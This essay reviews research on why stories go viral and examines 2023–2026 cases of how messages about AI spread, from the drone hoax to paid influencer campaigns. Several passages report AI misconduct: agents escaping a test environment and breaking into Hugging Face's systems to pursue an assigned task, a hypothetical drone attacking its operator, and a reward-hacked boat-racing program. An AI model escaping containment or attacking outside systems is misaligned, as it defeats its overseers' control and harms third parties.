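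A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in size. If each person who shares a rumour leads *R* others to share it on average, and *R* is below 1, the expected cascade contains

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) people.

With *R* = 0.5, the average cascade reaches 2 people. If *R* rises by 70 percent, to 0.85, the average is 6.7, more than three times as large, even though the story spreads in the same way. Ugander concluded that demoting accounts with many followers or flagging long chains would slow true and false stories alike. He preferred measures that make each person less likely to share a falsehood, such as asking people to think about accuracy first.

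Researchers have to partly infer the routes by which tweets spread, because Twitter's records showed who posted a tweet and who retweeted it, but not whose retweet each person had seen. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) compares several ways of inferring these missing links, which produce measurably different cascades from the same data.

A more basic limit is that the study's true rumours were claims somebody had doubted enough to check, and most accurate reporting never gets checked in this way. Vosoughi and colleagues tried to address this by having three students investigate 13,240 further cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and got nearly identical results. But a program built to detect rumours had picked those cascades, so the same limit applies. The study is therefore good evidence that false rumours spread faster than true ones, but much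 weaker evidence that false stories spread faster than accurate news in general.

### Negative words in headlines

Upworthy tested headlines by showing randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counting the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from an archive, with 53,699 headlines that visitors saw 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1 percent.

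The 2.3 percent is relative to a low starting point, since on average only 1.39 percent of people who saw a headline clicked on it. One more negative word lifts that to about 1.42 percent:

- **One headline in one test.** The average headline had about 3,800 views and 52 clicks. One negative word would add roughly one click.
- **A million readers.** Clicks would rise from 13,900 to about 14,220, a gain of 320. The other 985,780 people would still not click.
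- **Three negative words.** The gains compound to about 7 percent, or some 980 extra clicks per million.

An editor could not detect the effect of one word in a single test. By the standard formula, which Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) set out in *Power Analysis is Essential*, each version would need about 2.1 million viewers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.3 percent gain. A gain of that size is still well worth having commercially. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues have reviewed thousands of online experiments, mostly on design changes, and say that gains are typically under 1 percent and rarely above 2 or 3 percent. The choice of headline matters far more than any one word in it. In one of Upworthy's tests, 0.92 percent of viewers clicked on one headline and 0.21 percent clicked on another for the same story.

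Outside scientists noticed a fault in the data. According to Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, a caching error probably interfered with random assignment between June 2013 and January 2014, affecting 22 percent of the tests. Robertson's team dropped those tests and got nearly the same results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025) also checked the findings in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, using two language models to judge the tone of whole headlines instead of counting words from a list. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer.

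Robertson's team had expected words of anger, fear and sadness all to raise clicks, but only sad words did. Fearful words lowered clicks slightly, and angry words had no clear effect. Moral words also lowered clicks. The researchers suggest that people click in private but share in public, so a post may need anger or fear to be shared but not to be read.

*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 headlines from the archive and found that negative language and language about group identity each added to a headline's success.

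### Moral and emotional words

Researchers studying what people share online have focused on words that are both moral and emotional. Hendrix (2021) gives "fight" and "war" as examples in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*. Brady and colleagues (2017) found in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* that each such word in a tweet about same-sex marriage, gun control or climate change was associated with about 20 percent more retweets. They called this pattern moral contagion.

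Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced that result from the original data, then tried the method on six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them. To show how easily such data yield a correlation, they also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. This meaningless measure predicted more sharing in four of the six collections and did better than the count of moral-emotional words in five. Analysts have to decide which differences between tweets to adjust for, such as length, topic, author and attached pictures, and how to treat the few posts that go viral. By varying these decisions, Burton and colleagues could make the effect of moral-emotional words positive, negative or absent.

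The original group responded with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025). Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the study on 849,266 messages under a preregistered plan and found 15 percent more sharing per moral-emotional word. They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and estimated an increase of 12 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 19. At that rate, a post with three such words would get about 40 percent more shares, compared with 73 percent under the 2017 estimate.

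The finding no longer looks like a fluke of three topics, though the new figures show a smaller effect. They do not fully resolve Burton's other criticism. Pooling many correlations makes the estimate more precise but does not rule out other explanations, because people who write "war" in a tweet differ in other ways from those who don't. The effect also seems to depend on the subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people could blame an individual. When the subject was a problem of governance, such language had a weaker effect and sometimes made posts spread less.

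### Outrage and unreliable sources

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) connected research on outrage with research on falsehood in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*. They examined more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets from 2017, 2020 and 2021, and sorted the links by professional ratings of their source websites. On Twitter, the odds of an outraged response were on average 1.86 times as high for links to low-quality sites as for links to reliable ones. If a link to a reliable site had a 20 percent chance of provoking outrage, a link to an unreliable site would have about a 32 percent chance. On Facebook, links to low-quality sites drew more angry reactions in every comparison.

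Outrage was also associated with more sharing, for both reliable and unreliable sources. On Facebook the association was somewhat stronger for unreliable sources in all three comparisons. On Twitter it was stronger for unreliable sources in two comparisons and for reliable sources in the third. The Twitter figures alone can't show whether outrage or sharing came first, because a widely shared tweet gets more replies and so is more likely to get an outraged one.

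Two experiments with 1,475 people in total tested how outrage affects people's willingness to share headlines and their ability to judge whether headlines are true. One group said how likely they were to share each of 20 headlines, which included true and false ones, some of them outrageous. They were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, and falsity made no clear difference. The other group judged the accuracy of the same sort of headlines. They could tell true from false reasonably well, and outrage didn't affect how well they did. People apparently share some headlines without considering whether they are true, even when they could tell.

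On Facebook, links that drew more anger also got more shares from people who had not opened them. McLoughlin's team conclude that reminders about accuracy, the remedy Ugander favoured, may do little to curb sharing driven by outrage, because the person sharing wants to express a moral position. This is plausible but less firmly established than their other results, because every other emotional reaction on Facebook, including love, also went with sharing unread. Rating whole websites also misclassifies some stories, since unreliable sites publish true stories and reliable ones make mistakes.

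The paper's title overstates its evidence. Outrage helps unreliable sources largely because they provoke more of it, and reliable sources that provoke as much get a similar benefit. Brady told Northwestern University, in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online, new Northwestern study suggests* (2024), that "both algorithms and human psychology are to blame". Observing posts on a platform cannot separate the two, because the ranking algorithm has already determined which posts people could react to.

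### What happens when researchers change the feed

Milli's team separated them by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, and the team also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order without being told which feed they came from.

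The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen ranked tweet would be angrier than a randomly chosen recent one about 63 percent of the time. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling slightly worse about those opponents. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted. When the team ordered tweets by what participants said they valued, anger and hostility fell, but people may have seen more tweets that agreed with their views.

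The audit measured reactions to single tweets on one occasion. The largest experiments on lasting changes in opinion took place on Facebook and Instagram around the American election of November 2020, when outside academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random share of more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more political content, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, did not measurably change. A second experiment removed reshared posts, and another reduced the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither changed political attitudes.

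The rise in untrustworthy content in the chronological feed suggests that ranking does not always favour falsehood. Facebook also lowered the rank of sources it considered unreliable, and the chronological feed lost that filter. However, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that Meta's emergency measures around the election had cut misinformation in the ordinary feed by about a quarter, so the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean one. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, described the academics' freedom as "independence by permission", because Meta controlled the data and knew what they could be used to study.

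Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on X feeds without needing the platform's consent. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers equate a shift of this size with around three years of change in American attitudes.

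A larger experiment on X helps explain why the results differ. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on some current issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who moved the other way did not become less conservative on them. The researchers think the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left it. The 2020 experiments on Facebook mostly tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed they have used for years. If the researchers' explanation is right, such a test could find no effect even where the ranking had had one.

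### How much falsehood people see

A 70 percent advantage in retweets would matter little if false content were a tiny part of what people see. Ceren Budak and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, argue that public debate wrongly assumes that the average person sees a great deal of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are mainly responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation. They conclude from the research that exposure is low on average and concentrated in a small fringe that actively looks for such material. Milli's team cite similar evidence from YouTube, where many people reach extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links rather than recommendations.

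In a study of Twitter during the 2016 election, Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news sources. This concentration means that tweet counts can mislead. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* found that fake and extremely biased news made up 25 percent of the tweets that linked to news outlets, but only 12 percent after adjusting for how much some users posted. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* cites an estimate that the average American adult saw just over one false item during that campaign.

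In France the amounts were smaller still. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* identified 4,888 shares of fake news links in 60 million tweets around the 2017 election, or 0.008 percent, although the paper gives the figure as 0.081 percent. Fake stories still got nearly four times as many shares each as debunkings did. The list of false stories came from one newspaper, Le Monde, so it must have missed some.

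In *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), Sacha Altay and colleagues argue that researchers tend to study what they can count, such as shares. But sharing a story does not show that a person believed it, and believing it may not change what they do. People often accept a false claim because it suits views they already hold.

One reply to the sceptics is that an average hides the people who see the most, and a small fringe can do harm, for example by threatening officials. Another is that most of the research comes from the United States and Western Europe, as Budak's team acknowledge. The most useful reply concerns content that fact-checkers have not flagged as false. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2024) estimated how links on Facebook had affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine by multiplying each link's views by the persuasive effect that experiments suggested it would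 have. Links flagged as false had few views. By this estimate, unflagged stories that encouraged doubt reduced willingness about 46 times as much, because far more people saw them. A typical example was an accurate report, in a respectable newspaper, that a doctor had died after being vaccinated. The experiments may exaggerate what a headline does in ordinary life, but the difference in views comes from recorded data.

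### What might carry over to AI

None of these studies looked specifically at posts about AI, so applying them to AI is inference. The research on falsehood applies least, because Vosoughi's data included only claims that fact-checkers had judged, and most talk of catastrophe consists of forecasts, which they cannot mark true or false. That research could apply to invented evidence, such as a fabricated AI incident. The vaccine study is a closer parallel, since the K3 affair mostly involved true facts presented selectively. An accurate headline about one coding test might reach millions without giving fact-checkers a reason to object, even if it left out the hacking test K3 did badly on.

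The findings have mixed implications for warnings of extinction. Headlines about extinction are negative, which raised clicks on Upworthy, but also frightening, which lowered them. The warnings may also be novel only to people who haven't heard them before. The closest to direct evidence is the count of TikTok and YouTube videos, in which extinction received roughly 2 percent of the views. This suggests that ranking has not made extinction a large part of what people watch. The count can't show whether ranking helped or hurt these videos, which would require comparing views per video for extinction and other subjects among creators with similar followings.

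Talk of beating China has more of the features associated with sharing. "War", which Alexandr Wang used in his newspaper advertisement about AI, is one of the moral-emotional words, and the race frame divides the world into "us" and "them". But the research on hostile posts concerns American parties, whose supporters argue with each other on the same platform. A post against China may find few opponents among American users, and so get fewer of the replies that Twitter weighted so heavily. If so, an accusation against a fellow American over China should do better than praise of American leadership, as in the example of the senator, though none of these studies tested this.

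The effect of nuclear comparisons is harder still to predict, because a familiar image is easy to grasp but not novel. A publisher could test them as Upworthy tested its headlines, by randomly showing readers the same AI story with or without the atomic bomb in the headline. Detecting a 10 percent change in clicks would take about 114,000 viewers per version, and detecting an effect the size of Robertson's would take over 2 million, which only a large publisher or a platform could supply. Researchers without such access could collect public posts and compare how often people shared those with and without a nuclear comparison, matching posts by author and week. They could use Burton's letters X, Y and Z as a check. If the letters predicted sharing as well as the word "Oppenheimer" did, the result would not be evidence that the nuclear comparison affected sharing.

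## Viral stories and paid campaigns about AI

Large studies of posts usually leave out who started a particular story, who paid for it and whether anyone corrected it. Case reports supply these details. They show how a message can spread, but not how often this happens or whom the messages persuade. The best-known cases are also unusual, since most people heard of them because they were hugely popular or somebody investigated them.

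### The drone that killed nobody

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary of his talk described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final order. According to the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, Hamilton said training had taught the system to prefer destroying the missiles, so it attacked the operator who told it not to. He said that after further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

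Social media users and some news outlets repeated the story as an account of a real Air Force simulation. An Air Force spokesperson denied it, as Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports. On 2 June the society added a notice to its website in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and had described a thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run, but concluded that no evidence for the story remained after its source withdrew it.

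There is no sign that anyone paid to spread the story, and no count of its total reach. One tweet that Full Fact quoted had hundreds of shares. The story was misinformation even if nobody meant to deceive. Journalists had a named colonel and a respected professional society's account, which are normally good sources, but a call to the Air Force before publication would probably have stopped the story.

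The correction reached only some of the places the claim had appeared. The War Zone, a defence news site, added Hamilton's retraction to its article, but the article's web address still describes a drone that "went full terminator". Anyone who saw only a screenshot of the original claim would have missed the update.

Hamilton withdrew his claim that the event had happened but still called it a "plausible outcome". AI researchers had already seen harmless versions of the problem. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The drone story fairly illustrates how a badly chosen reward can go wrong, provided the speaker says it is hypothetical.

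### An essay that compared AI to Covid

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who heads a company that sells an AI writing assistant, published the essay *Something big is happening in AI* on X (Shumer, 2026). He asked readers to "think back to February 2020", when most people ignored reports of a virus spreading abroad. He thought AI was at the same stage of something much bigger than Covid. He repeated a prediction by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and advised readers to get their finances in order.

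Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* gave an early count of 33 million views and 53,000 likes, or about one like for every 620 views. Fanpage.it's *Cosa dice il saggio virale sull'IA* reported that 80 million people had read the essay in two days. Far fewer people can have read it, because the essay was several thousand words long and X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. X can also count the same person more than once.

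Shumer had an obvious commercial interest. Tim Rice of the conservative Daily Wire described him as a "guy who sells AI tools" telling people that their only way out was to pay for such tools. It was less obvious that AI had helped write the essay. When a reader asked, Shumer said that it "obviously" had, but that the ideas were entirely his own. Megan McArdle of The Washington Post thought this supported his case, since a text written by AI had convinced so many people. Although the essay's success suggests that AI can help write a popular essay, it is weak evidence that AI will replace lawyers.

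Shumer later wrote that he had not meant to scare anyone, according to Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*. He said people had a right to prepare even if there was only a small chance that events would go as he expected. This position is easier to defend than his claim in the essay that the change had "already started".

The essay's central analogy compared the present to February 2020. Most people remember that Covid went from a distant rumour to a shutdown of ordinary life within weeks, and the analogy suggests that those who now dismiss warnings about AI will look as foolish as those who dismissed warnings about Covid. But such warnings do not always come true. In 1976 American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people against swine flu, but the epidemic never came. Richard Neustadt, who with Ernest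 May taught officials to list likenesses and differences between past and present, had studied that case.

AI also spreads differently from a virus, because employers must decide to use it and reorganise work around it, whereas a virus passes between people whether they want it or not. Shumer partly acknowledged this, writing that the disruption would take time to "ripple through the economy".

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, objected to the comparison on other grounds. They agreed that AI completes complex tasks quickly, but thought that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people. They added that the panicked behaviour of 2020 was a poor response even to Covid. Both work with the Abundance Institute and, like Shumer, were promoting a policy along with a view of the technology. Their alternatives included state laws protecting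 a "right to compute" against government limits.

Some critics claimed more than the evidence supported. Harry Khachatrian, a software engineer and film critic, wrote that AI could not do any of what Shumer described. By the end of 2026, AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That supports Shumer's account of programming but does not show whether his forecasts about other professions are right.

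### How people retold the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, one of several such escapes that AI companies reported that year. People who retold the story gave different impressions of its scale. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, wrote that two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped, whereas Gibbons described a test of tens of thousands of agents. Both can be right, because many agents can run on copies of one model. But readers who hear of tens of thousands of agents may imagine a much larger attack than readers who hear of two models.

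"Escape" also suggests a prisoner who wants to be free, but by Gibbons's account, the agents were seeking information they needed for their assigned task. That is still alarming, perhaps more so, because it means an ordinary goal was enough to lead them to attack an outside company.

PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) linked to a story headlined "AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans". The headline is true in that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people had built the agents, given them a task and started the test. A reader who took the headline literally would have misunderstood what happened.

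Others used the incident to argue for controlling the pace of AI development. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that month asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" it. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* translated a September post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, who said that the attack was dangerous but had also made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace.

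The podcaster Liron Shapira, who campaigns on existential risk, used more dramatic language. His episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* included a chapter called "The Break-Ins Keep Coming" and another about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. His notes also linked to an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and to a forensic report that the research group Palisade helped write. Listeners who doubted the story could follow these links to detailed evidence, whereas a sceptic who checked the drone story in 2023 would have found a retraction.

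Specialists discussed the incident intensely, but most people in the focus groups that Engagious ran in August had not heard of it.

### A resignation with more than 170 million views

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

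Lichtenberg compares the response to Coxon's post with the response to earlier resignations. A similar post by Jan Leike, a much more senior researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. One by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days and later 170 million. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, who had campaigned for a ban on state AI rules, called the risk "scary as hell".

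Several things could explain the difference, though one case is not enough to tell how much each mattered. The Hugging Face incident had happened two months earlier, and Coxon had given The Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview. According to Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted him within 15 minutes. Early reactions can raise a post in a feed that ranks by engagement. Anthropic colleagues also vouched for him publicly, though the post may already have been spreading by then.

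The forecast is contested, but Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe can be partly checked. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said he put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Hubinger's estimate supports the general claim, but it covers the period to about 2036, several years past the end of this decade.

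News reports often called Coxon a whistleblower, a word that suggests he had exposed wrongdoing. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later.

Critics then looked into Coxon's financial interests and backers. He said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. Townhall, a conservative site, reported that in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation financed largely by Dustin Moskovitz, a donor to groups that favour strict AI regulation. It conceded that this did not disprove his claims.

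The dispute over disclosure is more serious. On 9 September a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he answered "Not at all". The technology publication Pirate Wires later reported, citing an email and two people with direct knowledge, that the public relations firm DEY. had been trying to book an interview for him that day. DEY. represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction from AI. Neither Coxon nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

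Coxon told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation before he posted, but had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treats the email as proof that he lied, but the email is dated the day after he posted, so it does not contradict what he told the newspaper. His answer to Fox was misleading, however, if the firm was already working with him when he gave it. None of these accounts identifies anyone who paid for the firm's work. A hidden publicist would make Coxon's account of his own campaign less reliable, but has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

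### Creators paid to warn about China

WIRED reported in May 2026 that Build American AI, a non-profit, was running an influencer campaign. A marketing agency working on the campaign offered creators about $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The non-profit is tied to Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that the fund promised to oppose policies that help China gain the lead in AI. Shapira's notes link to a New York Times report that Brockman later backed out of a second $25 million donation.

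IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises WIRED's findings. In the campaign's first phase, creators praised American AI in lifestyle posts about family routines or productivity. In the second, agencies wanted them to say that China's progress could threaten American jobs, privacy and national security. In the suggested scripts, creators would mention the need to stay ahead of China while cooking or looking after children. Some creators accepted, but others refused because they disliked the emphasis on China or did not want to make their lifestyle videos political.

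Some posts were labeled as ads but did not make clear who was paying. A viewer who sees "ad" on a video about how a mother uses her chatbot during the day will probably assume that a chatbot company paid for it, and may judge the passage about China differently on learning that a political group did. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects influencers to disclose payment for promoting a product, but the Federal Election Commission does not require them to tell viewers that a political campaign has paid them. This leaves a gap for videos about rivalry with China, which need not mention a product or a candidate.

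The scripts were one-sided but not necessarily false. China's progress could well create risks for American security, and a creator might sincerely believe that it does. The objection is that viewers could not tell whether a mother was expressing her own worry or reading from a script.

These accounts don't include totals for the campaign's views or spending. At $5,000 each, 200 videos would cost $1 million, or one percent of a $100 million fund, so the campaign need not have been a large expense for such a group. *Memes > Doom*, the 2026 count of TikTok and YouTube videos, had no category for rivalry between states, so it can't be used to check whether the campaign made the subject more common.

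### Creators paid to warn about AI

AI safety groups also pay creators. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments, runs a programme that funds people who make videos and other content about AI risk. ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has sponsored YouTube videos, including an October 2025 episode of the popular science channel SciShow that named ControlAI as its partner. Other groups teach creators about AI risk and help them find an audience.

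Some creators have refused money from the safety side too, including Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a large YouTube following. Viewers hardly ever learn of such refusals. They see only the creators who accepted, many of whom probably already agreed with the message, and may think their favourite channels reached the same conclusion independently.

Training is harder to disclose than sponsorship. A sponsor pays for a particular video, and the creator can say so at the start. Someone who spends weeks on a paid course about AI risk and makes an unsponsored video a year later has no obvious place to mention the course, although it may have shaped everything in the video. Workshops that universities and companies hold for journalists raise the same difficulty.

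SciShow's disclosure was better than that of the Build American AI posts whose funder was unclear. But one episode and some posts from another campaign are too little evidence that safety groups are generally more open than their opponents. Naming ControlAI also did not tell viewers who finances it.

### A covert campaign against data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably operating from China, that OpenAI had banned. It calls the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". The group's operators asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. Accounts on X, probably fake, posted the results next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese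 technology company with provincial government clients.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. Its instructions were to show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked this group to other X accounts that claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI says that claim was entirely false.

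Neither campaign had much success. Most posts drew little or no visible reaction, and OpenAI put the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, which means it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts. The scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 before he joined OpenAI, has six categories, the highest for operations that lead to a policy response or a call for violence.

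OpenAI has unusually direct evidence for part of this, because it could read what the operators asked ChatGPT to do. One of them called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The evidence linking the operators to the false data-theft claims is weaker, though it gives reasonable grounds for suspicion. ChatGPT did not write those posts, so OpenAI relied on how the accounts behaved. They had reposted or quoted the same material as the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, sometimes within hours, and most were new and had few followers.

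OpenAI also has an interest in the subject. It depends on new data centres, which the report describes as a foundation of American technological leadership, and the operators targeted its reputation. Its president has helped finance a fund that warns about China. Opponents of a local data centre could reasonably worry that the report would make them look like dupes of Beijing. According to Shapira's notes, the journalist Robert Wright had written in May about a pro-AI lobby that smeared Senator Bernie Sanders and two AI researchers as tools of China. OpenAI did say that the operators were exploiting real public concerns in a legitimate debate, and that it had found no sign that they shifted opinion.

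The claim about electricity also had some factual basis. In 2025, the independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, named data centres as the main reason for higher prices in PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available in future. The deception was that Chinese operators posed as American householders. An American who makes the same argument under her own name is not lying or helping a foreign campaign.

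OpenAI can detect operations like this only if they use its products. It noted the irony of the operators using American AI to attack American AI, and said that Chinese "cyber special operations" tend to rely on Chinese open-weight models. A better-run campaign using such a model would not appear in OpenAI's records, so the weak results in its report may not be typical.

### Whether extinction warnings are advertising

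Many people suspect that talk of extinction helps to sell AI, which is why Coxon said his post was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, defends this suspicion in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that AI companies need enormous investment and can justify it only if their technology seems enormously powerful. A technology that could end civilisation could presumably also do routine work such as answering emails. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends them to.

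Serazio accepts that the risk may also be real, and says the warnings may be both "alarmist and advertising". This position is stronger than the common charge that executives invent the danger to raise their share price. The argument for the danger is also older than the companies. Alan Turing, who had no AI product to sell, said in a 1951 talk that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.

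Some evidence contradicts the idea that fear sells AI. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. Companies apparently prefer to promise convenience when they pay to reach consumers. In the 2025 Science Communication experiment, a frightening article also lowered people's expectations of AI and raised support for regulating it, neither of which a seller would want.

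However, investors may react differently from consumers. Anthropic went public ten weeks after Coxon's post, and the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) called the offering the largest on record. The warnings evidently did not scare investors away, but that does not show that the warnings attracted them. A randomised study could show investors a company description with or without an extinction warning and ask what they would pay for the shares. None of the experiments on AI messages did this.

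The heads of AI companies also disagree about slowing development, although they all have products to sell. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, according to Asianet Newsable, while Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang have argued against broad slowdowns. If commercial interest alone produced the warnings, Zuckerberg should be issuing them too. A critic could reply that leading companies gain from rules that slow their competitors, which would explain the split even if the warnings were insincere. That explanation fits Amodei and Altman better than it fits researchers who resign.

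People also accused Coxon of opposite motives. According to Serazio, Coxon's post helped advertise the industry. Parker Thayer, of the conservative Capital Research Center, thought it was the start of a well-funded operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Critics can find a motive for almost any speaker, including the accusers themselves. For example, people who oppose regulation benefit when the public dismisses warnings as marketing.

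A speaker's interest therefore does not settle whether a claim is true, but it matters most when listeners have only the speaker's word. Coxon said he heard executives express fears in private that they played down in public, and a listener who cannot check this has reason to ask what he stands to gain. The speaker's interest matters less when others can examine the evidence, as METR did for the Hugging Face incident.

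Serazio begins his essay by describing a rogue AI model and leading experts calling for a halt, then reveals that he is describing March 2023. The repetition makes the warnings look like a routine, although the evidence changed between the two episodes. Two months after the 2023 letter, the best-known story of an AI attacking people turned out to be a thought experiment. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into a real company's systems, though they had not killed anyone.

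### Accuracy, disclosure and reach

| Case | Accuracy | Payment and disclosure | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone, 2023 | False as a report of an event | No payment reported | Hundreds of shares for one tweet; no total |
| Shumer's essay, 2026 | Forecasts of uncertain accuracy | No payment reported; author sells AI tools and used AI to write it | 33 million views, later 80 million |
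| Hugging Face incident, 2026 | True, though some retellings mislead | No payment reported | No total |
| Coxon's post, 2026 | Contested forecast; colleagues partly confirmed his account of developers' beliefs | No payment reported; denied outside help that Pirate Wires says he had | Over 170 million views |
| Build American AI, 2026 | One-sided forecasts about China | About $5,000 a video; funder not always clear | No total |
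| ControlAI and SciShow, 2025 | Contested forecasts | Paid; sponsor named in the video | Not compared here |
| Chinese networks, 2025–26 | Electricity claim has support; data-theft claim false, according to OpenAI | Operators hid their identity | Little or no engagement |

The table does not show that spontaneous posts reach more people than paid campaigns. X displays a view count on each post, so anyone can report the reach of a single essay or resignation post. A campaign divided among many creators has no public total, and only the agency or its client could calculate one.

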